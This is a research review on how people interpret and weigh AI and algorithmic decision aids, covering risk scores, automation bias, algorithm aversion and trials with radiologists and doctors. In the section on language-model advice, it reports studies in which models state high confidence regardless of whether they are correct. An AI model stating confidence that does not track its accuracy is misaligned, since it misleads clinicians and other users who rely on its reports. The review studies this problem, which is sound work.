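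| Number | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 30% | If the tool is calibrated, about 30 of 100 such defendants will miss court or be arrested |
| Confidence in the classification | 70% | The estimated chance that the answer "no" is right for this defendant |
| Overall performance | AUC of 0.67 | How well the tool ranks defendants in general, which is the same figure whoever the defendant is |

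A tool's confidence alone doesn't show whether a defendant's risk is high or low. If the tool predicts whether a defendant will abscond or be arrested, it is 90% confident in a "no" when the risk is 10%, and 90% confident in a "yes" when the risk is 90%. Its confidence is lowest when the risk is 50%. A risk that high could be decisive for a judge, but an operator might dismiss the output as a coin toss.

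People can also mistake overall accuracy for risk. The hypothetical sepsis alert in the previous section classified 898 of 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of about 90%, but only 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A nurse who knows the alert is "90% accurate" could easily think that a flagged patient is 90% likely to be septic. An alert that never went off would be even more accurate, at 98%, because only 20 of the 1,000 patients have the condition.

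### When the score changes the question

In the studies described so far, the form of the output affected people's estimates of risk. Green and Chen asked whether seeing a score also changes how much weight people give to risk relative to other aims, such as a defendant's liberty.

This is hard to test. If people detain more defendants after seeing a score, they may have become more cautious, or the score may have raised their estimates of the risk. Asking each person for both an estimate and a decision would itself make them think about risk, so Green and Chen used separate groups. They recruited 2,140 laypeople online and gave each of them either bail cases or applications for government home improvement loans. Some participants estimated the risk in each case, and others decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Within each group, only some saw a tool's score, which gave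 the risk in steps of ten percentage points and came with no recommendation. Green and Chen used the average estimate from the first group as a proxy for what the deciders believed.

In both settings the score made the estimates more accurate, but it also changed the decisions people made at a given level of perceived risk.

With loans, the average perceived risk of default fell from 38.5% to 24.3% when people saw the score. In a simulation where people kept to the same standard, rejections also fell, from 22.2% to 14.9%, but actual rejections rose slightly, to 23.2%. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection from people who saw no score and an 18.8% chance from people who did. The score seems to have lowered people's threshold for refusing a loan.

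In the bail decisions, seeing the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. At a perceived risk of 30%, the score made detention 6.3 percentage points less likely, and at 60% it made it 8.7 points more likely. In the simulation, this change reduced detention for both white and Black defendants, but more for white defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points. This could be seen as an improvement, since fewer people went to jail, or as a harm, since white defendants benefited more. The participants don't seem to have noticed any change in themselves, since those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

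The weak point in the design is that it uses one group's estimates to represent another group's beliefs. The people who made estimates could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to keep their estimates close to the tool's. The deciders had no such reason and may have discounted the tool. If they thought the loan applicants were riskier than it indicated, some of their apparent extra caution was disbelief. Green and Chen say their data rule out a different explanation, that the score only made people more confident in their estimates.

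It's also uncertain whether professionals would react this way. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in each case. Seeing it made a negligible difference to their decisions overall. Still, the loan result shows the risk of judging a tool by whether people's estimates improve. The estimates improved a great deal in that setting, but the decisions didn't follow them.

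### Written advice from language models

Language models often give advice without a number, so readers have to judge from the prose how likely the advice is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability it assigns to each option. This internal confidence is informative, but people who chat with a model don't normally see it.

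In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of them old models by now. The AUC, here the chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than an incorrect one, was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. It was about 0.6 for the readers' estimates, only slightly better than guessing. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the information about which answers were doubtful that was available in the models' internal confidence.

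The readers also thought the multiple-choice answers were right more often than they were. This overestimate is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of those right. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would overestimate their accuracy on such a set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why the readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

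A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording of the models' answers. Each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence in the answers closely followed the opening phrase, although the researchers had dictated it regardless of the model's internal confidence. Readers also trusted answers with short explanations more than those with none, and trusted those with long explanations most. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, but they didn't help readers detect mistakes. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

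Later evidence on length is mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. But the study varied the chatbot's warmth and its use of the person's background, and length and readability changed along with these, so it can't isolate the effect of length or readability. Steyvers and colleagues varied length directly, so their evidence is better, at least for factual questions that people can't answer alone.

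Fluency has a similar effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people found fluent, well-structured text more trustworthy whether or not it was correct, and trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. This habit makes some sense with human advisers, because someone who doesn't know a subject usually has trouble writing smoothly about it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Conversation adds to the effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), conversations with a model were substantially more persuasive than fixed written hints or conversations with other people.

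Readers take "I am sure" at face value, but a model produces its statements of confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, and they need not match its internal probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models hedged little, and a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. The main claim of another paper is its title, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). A doctor who reads "I'm 95% confident this is viral" may treat the figure like a calibrated risk score, even if nobody has checked how often the model is right when it writes "95%".

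A general warning about language models can lower trust, which may be sensible, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who received information about the risks of using language models for health questions rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who didn't.

More specific wording can help people judge whether an output is correct. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges in which one partner told another where to place a puzzle piece, and judged from the reply whether the placement was correct. Only 36% of the placements on these puzzles were correct. When the replies were generic, participants rated the correctness of the placements at 78 out of 100 on average, with wrong placements rated as highly as right ones. When the replies were more detailed, the average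 fell to 67, and right placements were rated 17 points above wrong ones. In this case extra words made people less trusting and better at telling right placements from wrong ones, probably because they could compare the details with the instruction. When the replies included hedges, the average fell to 56 and the gap widened to 28 points.

The study also included an exploratory group of 42 people who read "self-hedged" replies. They thought these replies sounded about as unsure as the other hedged ones, but rated correct placements only 9 points higher than incorrect ones.

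## How do operators weigh an output against their own judgement?

An operator who understands an output still has to decide how much to revise her own judgement. If she thinks a patient's risk is 40% and the system's estimate is 70%, she could keep her estimate, adopt the system's or choose a figure in between.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists study this choice by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice and then asking for a second estimate. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

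weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If an operator first estimates 40%, sees a system output of 70%, and revises her estimate to 49%, her weight of advice is 9/30, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it.

People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). When the adviser is another person chosen at random, people would generally do better to move halfway, because averaging two people's estimates cancels out some of their errors. The more accurate the adviser is compared with the person taking the advice, the further that person should move, so moving 30% of the way is a mistake in some situations and sensible in others.

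The formula also treats advice as a point to move towards, and it is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate. Researchers commonly count any weight above 1 as 1, so an operator who goes past the advice is recorded as having matched it. But going past it can be reasonable, because the correct answer is sometimes higher than both the operator's estimate and the system's.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

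Suppose a doctor knows that 10% of patients like the one she is seeing have a certain disease, which is odds of 1:9. She examines the patient and finds a sign that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Multiplying the odds by four, the sign's likelihood ratio, gives 4:9, or a probability of about 31%.

She then sees a high risk score, which also has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the score comes from a blood test that is independent of her examination, the odds rise to 16:9 and the probability to 64%. If the score's only input is the sign she has just typed into the record, the probability is still 31%, and raising it to 64% would count the same sign twice.

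"Independent" here means that, among patients with the disease, those with the sign are no more likely than the others to have a high score, and that the same is true among patients without the disease. Real scores often overlap partly with what the operator already knows. If, among patients with the sign, a high score is only twice as common in those with the disease as in those without it, the odds of disease become 8:9, a probability of 47%.

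The screen may not help the doctor tell whether the score used her own examination or a blood test. From a starting risk of 10%, the score alone would imply a risk of 31%, which is what she already believes. If the system displays "31%", she may see agreement and leave her estimate alone. Her estimate is correct if the score used her examination, but far too low if it used a blood test.

### Radiologists and an AI that saw the same X-ray

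In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well professionals combine a system's output with their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI model, or both. For each finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether to treat or follow up.

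The researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and showed them 50 examples of its output. To judge accuracy, the researchers compared each assessment with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. That consensus could be wrong about a patient, but the main results held up when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

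The average effect combined gains and losses. The AI helped when it gave a finding a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

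log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Logarithms turn the multiplication in the doctor's example into addition, so each source can have its own weight. Someone who combines the sources correctly gives both a weight of 1 and adjusts the AI's likelihood ratio for what she already knows. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight (b = 0.26) than their own (d = 0.88). These weights apply to evidence on a logarithmic scale, so b is not a weight of advice. In the same model, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image.

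If the doctor in the earlier example used these weights, she would arrive at about 41% whether the score came from a blood test or from her own examination. That is much too low for the blood test, where the correct answer is 64%, and too high for the examination, where it is 31%.

Double counting can explain why the AI made some assessments worse, but giving the AI too little weight can't. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer than she started, whereas double counting can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates 45%, and the AI then gives 30%. That is evidence for the finding compared with the 10% base rate, but it is also lower than her own estimate from the same image, which may well be a reason to lower hers. If she treats the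 AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will raise hers instead. On average, the radiologists did raise their estimates when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, where correct updating would have lowered them.

The evidence for double counting is less direct than the evidence that the AI failed to help. Agarwal and colleagues inferred double counting by comparing three models of updating, an analysis they had not registered in advance. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. Results varied between individuals, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, it is best to give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

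### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's advice, but they might have done the same with a colleague's. Two well-known sets of experiments tested whether people treat advice differently because it comes from an algorithm, and their results seem to contradict each other.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the correct answers, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the answers, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

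People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it was the better forecaster. The same was true when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which human forecasters made almost twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who had seen both the model's and the human forecasters' results had seen the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

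People lost confidence in the model when it made mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in themselves after making larger ones. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither the model's results nor their own, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who forgives himself for choosing a slow route but stops trusting the satnav when it does the same.

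Logg and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred advice from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess towards it, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. Both descriptions were true, since the number was the average of 415 people's guesses. The person weighed 164 pounds, so even the group who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved much too little.

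People also gave more weight to the algorithm when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. So both teams found that people are willing to use an algorithm they have no experience of. The aversion appeared after people saw the algorithm make mistakes. Later writers often cite the 2015 paper as if it showed a general dislike of algorithms. But seeing mistakes doesn't always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments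 after seeing it err.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than someone else's. This suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is overconfidence in one's own judgement. One of Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 studies supports this explanation. When they paid people for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual 5, people became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, though they were no less confident in the model.

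Expertise seems to have a similar effect. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate because of it. The study included only 70 professionals, but they resemble the operators of real decision support systems more than people guessing weights from photographs do.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were more willing to use forecasts from an algorithm they knew was imperfect if they could modify those forecasts, even slightly.

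Whether people trust an algorithm over a human also depends on the task. The technology outlet Input describes an experiment in which 1,500 people looked at photographs of crowds and said whether a human's count or an algorithm's was more likely to be right. The larger the crowd, the more they favoured the algorithm, which is reasonable because large crowds are hard for a person to count.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays another explanation, that people are more open to algorithms when deciding for others than for themselves. This doesn't fit these two sets of experiments well. In both, most tasks were forecasts about strangers or public facts, and participants could earn money for their own accuracy. Experience of errors and confidence in one's own judgement are better supported explanations, because the researchers directly varied people's experience of errors and also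 varied whether the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgement.

### False alarms and misses

Operators respond differently to different kinds of system error. An alarm, for example, can go off when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) study how an aid's bias towards one type of error affects people's trust in it and dependence on it. In their simulated task, people avoid drone collisions with the help of an imperfect aid.

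Suppose a collision alarm monitors 1,000 encounters between drones, 100 of which would end in a collision if nobody acted. The designer can make the alarm sensitive, so that it catches all 100 but also goes off for 50 harmless encounters, or strict, so that it never goes off for a harmless encounter but misses 50 collisions. Both versions are right in 95% of encounters.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
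|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 150 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 67% | 100% |
| Silent encounters | 850 | 950 |
| Share of silent encounters that hide a collision | 0% | 5% |

An operator with the sensitive alarm learns that one alarm in three is false, so she starts checking before she acts, or responds more slowly. When it is silent, she can get on with other work without worrying. An operator with the strict alarm should act at once when it goes off, but she can't assume that silence means safety, so she has to keep watching the drones herself, which takes attention from her other tasks.

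Human factors researchers distinguish two kinds of dependence on alarms. They call acting on an alarm "compliance", and they use "reliance" in a narrow sense for taking silence to mean that all is well. Dixon and Wickens examined both in two experiments in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. Their reliance-compliance model links false alarms to weaker compliance and misses to weaker reliance.

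Responding less strongly to a system that often gives false alarms is partly good judgement. The sepsis alert in the earlier example was right about 14% of the time, and a nurse who treated every alert as an emergency would neglect her other patients. But a nurse who responds less strongly to alerts may also be slow to respond to the real ones. In a later experiment with Jason McCarley, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms weakened both people's response to alarms and their reliance on the system's silence. People may conclude from frequent false alarms that the whole system is poor, even if it has never missed anything.

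A single figure for accuracy or trust would not show these differences. Two operators could both rate their trust in the aid at 3 out of 5, even though one ignores its alarms and the other keeps checking whether it has missed something.

### Ambulance dispatchers and complex events

Designers often introduce decision support to help people with their hardest cases. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) examines whether emergency medical dispatchers use it that way. The dispatchers could let a system assign ambulances or choose the ambulances themselves. They used the system less as events became more complex, so it had the least influence on the cases where its help might have been most valuable.

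This is the reverse of the result with the crowd photographs, where people favoured the algorithm more as the task got harder. The results may differ because the tasks were hard for different reasons. A larger crowd has more people to count, but the task is the same. A complex emergency may involve facts that the system doesn't have, such as that a road is blocked or that a caller seems to be describing two separate accidents. A dispatcher may take over because she knows these facts, but she may also do so because she feels more responsible when the stakes are high, or because she is too confident in her ability to handle a difficult case.

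These explanations have different consequences for training and design, but knowing how often the dispatchers used the system isn't enough to tell them apart. Telling them apart would require comparing the ambulances the dispatchers chose with the ones the system would have sent, and how quickly each could have arrived.

The pattern also makes it harder to interpret how often operators accept a system's output. If dispatchers let the system handle simple calls, where they would have sent the same ambulance anyway, they could accept most of its assignments even if it changed few of their decisions. Weight of advice avoids this problem because it compares the final judgement with one the person made before seeing the output, but dispatchers rarely have time to record an initial judgement.

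### A field experiment in college admissions

Researchers can measure a score's influence on operators at work by randomly varying the score they see, without asking for an initial judgement. But giving some people falsely low scores would be unethical when the decision matters to them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) by using predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between similarly accurate models.

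Researchers worked with a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the pandemic, and applications had risen. To help admissions officers decide where to focus, it introduced a score from 1 to 10 that estimated each applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. The score didn't automatically admit or reject anyone, and officers still reviewed every application.

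Lee and colleagues built two models with the same method and types of data, such as grades, courses, essays and extracurricular activities. They trained one on applicants from the previous year and the other on those from the previous two years. The models performed almost equally well on earlier applicants, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 in one test and 0.809 and 0.820 in another. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points on the ten-point scale, and the models disagreed most often in the middle of the scale.

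For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. The officers didn't know which model it came from. If the score influenced their decisions, applicants shown with their higher score should have been more likely to be admitted than similar applicants shown with their lower score.

| | Applicants | Admission rate with lower score on screen | Admission rate with higher score on screen | Difference (percentage points) |
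|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.29 |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.56 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.42 |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall difference of 0.42 points has a standard error of 0.33, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If officers were following the scores, one would also expect the effect to grow steadily with the gap between them, but it didn't. Showing the higher score appeared to reduce the chance of admission by 3.7 points when the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, and to raise it by the same amount when the second model's score was four points higher, which looks like noise. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

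Lee and colleagues say their data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter, which would matter a lot to anyone near the borderline. The experiment therefore shows that officers didn't simply follow the score, but it can't show that the choice of model made no practical difference.

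The officers may have given the score very little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Lee and colleagues explain that their experiment can't separate these possibilities. Higher scores went with higher admission rates, but this doesn't show that the officers used the score, because a model trained on the university's past decisions should predict its current ones even if nobody looks at the score.

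Officers may be right to give the models little weight, because the models' main inputs came from the same applications that the officers read. The officers also had recommendation letters that the models lacked. An officer who has read an applicant's grades and essays is therefore in much the same position as the doctor whose risk score is based on her own examination. The score might still alert the officer to something she overlooked, but it gives her little new evidence about the applicant. The radiologists, by contrast, were less accurate than they could have been because they gave the AI little weight.

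The score may also have had limited influence because the university presented it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and because the officers were experienced and had the authority to make their own judgements. Lee and colleagues didn't vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which mattered. They expect scores could have more influence where staff have less expertise or discretion, or where an institution rewards them for following the output.

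Experienced professionals with plenty of discretion sometimes respond to scores. Lee and colleagues describe Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

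## Why do operators accept outputs that are wrong?

The admissions officers seem to have given their scores little weight, and the Virginia judges used theirs less over time. By contrast, in a simulator experiment that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, pilots often followed an automated checklist that was wrong. During a simulated engine fire, it told them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75% complied even though the cockpit instruments contradicted it, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

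### Errors in the cockpit

Mosier continued this work with Linda Skitka, Mark Burdick and others. In a 1998 study, she and her colleagues counted both commission and omission errors as automation bias. Shutting down the wrong engine is a commission error. A pilot makes an omission error if, for example, the aircraft drifts off its altitude on autopilot, no alert sounds, and he doesn't notice that the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan.

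In both cases the pilot could have found evidence that something was wrong. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument agrees with it has made a mistake but hasn't shown automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick thought the main cause was that people save effort where they can, and an output gives them an answer without any work. Another possible cause is the belief that computers decide better than people. The evidence suggests that each matters in different conditions. In one of Skitka's studies, belief in computers' better judgment strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer despite contrary information that was easy to see. In a later study, its link to commission errors was fairly weak. Skitka and her colleagues concluded that attention and effort matter more when contrary information is harder to get.

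Experience doesn't reliably protect people. In the 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The same problem occurs outside simulators. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

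### Looking without seeing

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and explained most automation bias as a problem of attention. An operator who oversees a reliable system has other things to do, and her checks usually confirm its output. If she skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she has a reason to skip the next one. On this account, a controller who stops watching an automated process and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may be making the same mistake.

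*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examined what such operators look at. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, they had to diagnose the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, which they could check by clicking on the relevant readings. The other 14 had no aid. All the students had trained for several hours and passed a test, and the researchers had told those with the aid to check its diagnoses because it was not perfect. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

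Eighteen of the 42 students ordered the wrong repair. The fault wasn't too hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid did so. Only 7 of the 18 had skipped any of the readings they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong, and the other 11 had opened them all.

The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, as people would if they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right.

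In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the aid's last diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

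Eleven people are too few to show how common each pattern is. The questions tested memory as well as attention. Nearly all the students who caught the error remembered their readings, but discovering a contradiction may have made the readings memorable. The timing data from the first experiment don't have this weakness, and they support the same explanation.

If operators can view information without taking it in, a record of what they opened on their screens is weak evidence that they checked an output. For example, a hospital's log might show that a doctor viewed a patient's blood results before accepting a diagnosis, but not whether she took them in.

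In the second experiment, students who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Half the students saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 2 of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. All of them had been warned that it could fail, so seeing it fail seems to have taught them something that the warning hadn't.

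The form of the output may matter too. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Wrong information from an aid made the pilots perform worse than they did with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as describing the ice. In the capsule experiment, however, students made about as many commission errors when the aid only gave a diagnosis as when it also listed the repairs or carried them out. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

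### Failing to check and deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two types of automation bias. In the "weak" type, the operator doesn't consult available evidence. In the "strong" type, she considers the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway. They regard the weak type as a form of negligence, and the strong type as treating the system's judgement as more authoritative than one's own.

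The students who looked at the evidence without taking it in don't fit neatly into either category. "Negligence" seems harsh, because they did what a careful operator is supposed to do, but they can't have deferred despite evidence they didn't register.

How to prevent these errors depends on why the operator accepted the output. A nurse who accepts a wrong alert because she didn't open the patient's chart may need more time or an easier way to reach the chart. Neither will help a nurse who has read the chart and thinks the alert is wrong, but assumes the computer knows better.

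There is some evidence that people defer in this way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted a figure that contradicted their independent assessment. The change made 38 of these estimates worse and 29 better.

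In another experiment they cite, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger in a game about trust. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did after advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label alone seems to have led people to act against their own assessment, though a game between strangers is very different from a professional's ordinary work.

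### Mammograms

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced rated 82% correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and to 46% even for the most experienced. Experience therefore made a visible difference only when the suggestion was wrong.

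These figures don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because both come from readings with a suggestion on the screen. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, right suggestions raised her accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If she would have rated only 40% correctly, right suggestions raised it by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

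### Heart sounds

An operator may also have to notice that a system that used to work has broken. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In their study, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests.

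The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90% were correct for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and none for the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so they must have overridden it more often than they followed it, but they would have done better without it. Half of them had also judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these unaided judgements did not decline significantly, and from the second block onwards it was higher than that of the participants' final answers.

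Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the participants judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer, which also tested cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept an output. The researchers expected it to help participants catch the AI's errors, but it didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the size of this gap is uncertain. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

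Participants' loss of confidence in themselves may explain the failure. Those who judged first became less sure of their initial answers as the experiment went on, even though the answers were no less accurate. They may have taken their growing disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were doing badly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this explanation tentatively, since they didn't set out to test it.

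The AI's decline was also unusually fast and steep. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the wrong answers and the mismatched pictures appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. A hospital system might decline less sharply, and its users would have other patients to attend to, so the failure could be harder to notice. But they would also have the patient in front of them and other test results, which the participants lacked.

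### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

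*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the doctors used the AI advice, although they didn't have to. Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

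These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received good advice in three of its six cases. If the errors did no harm in those three, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

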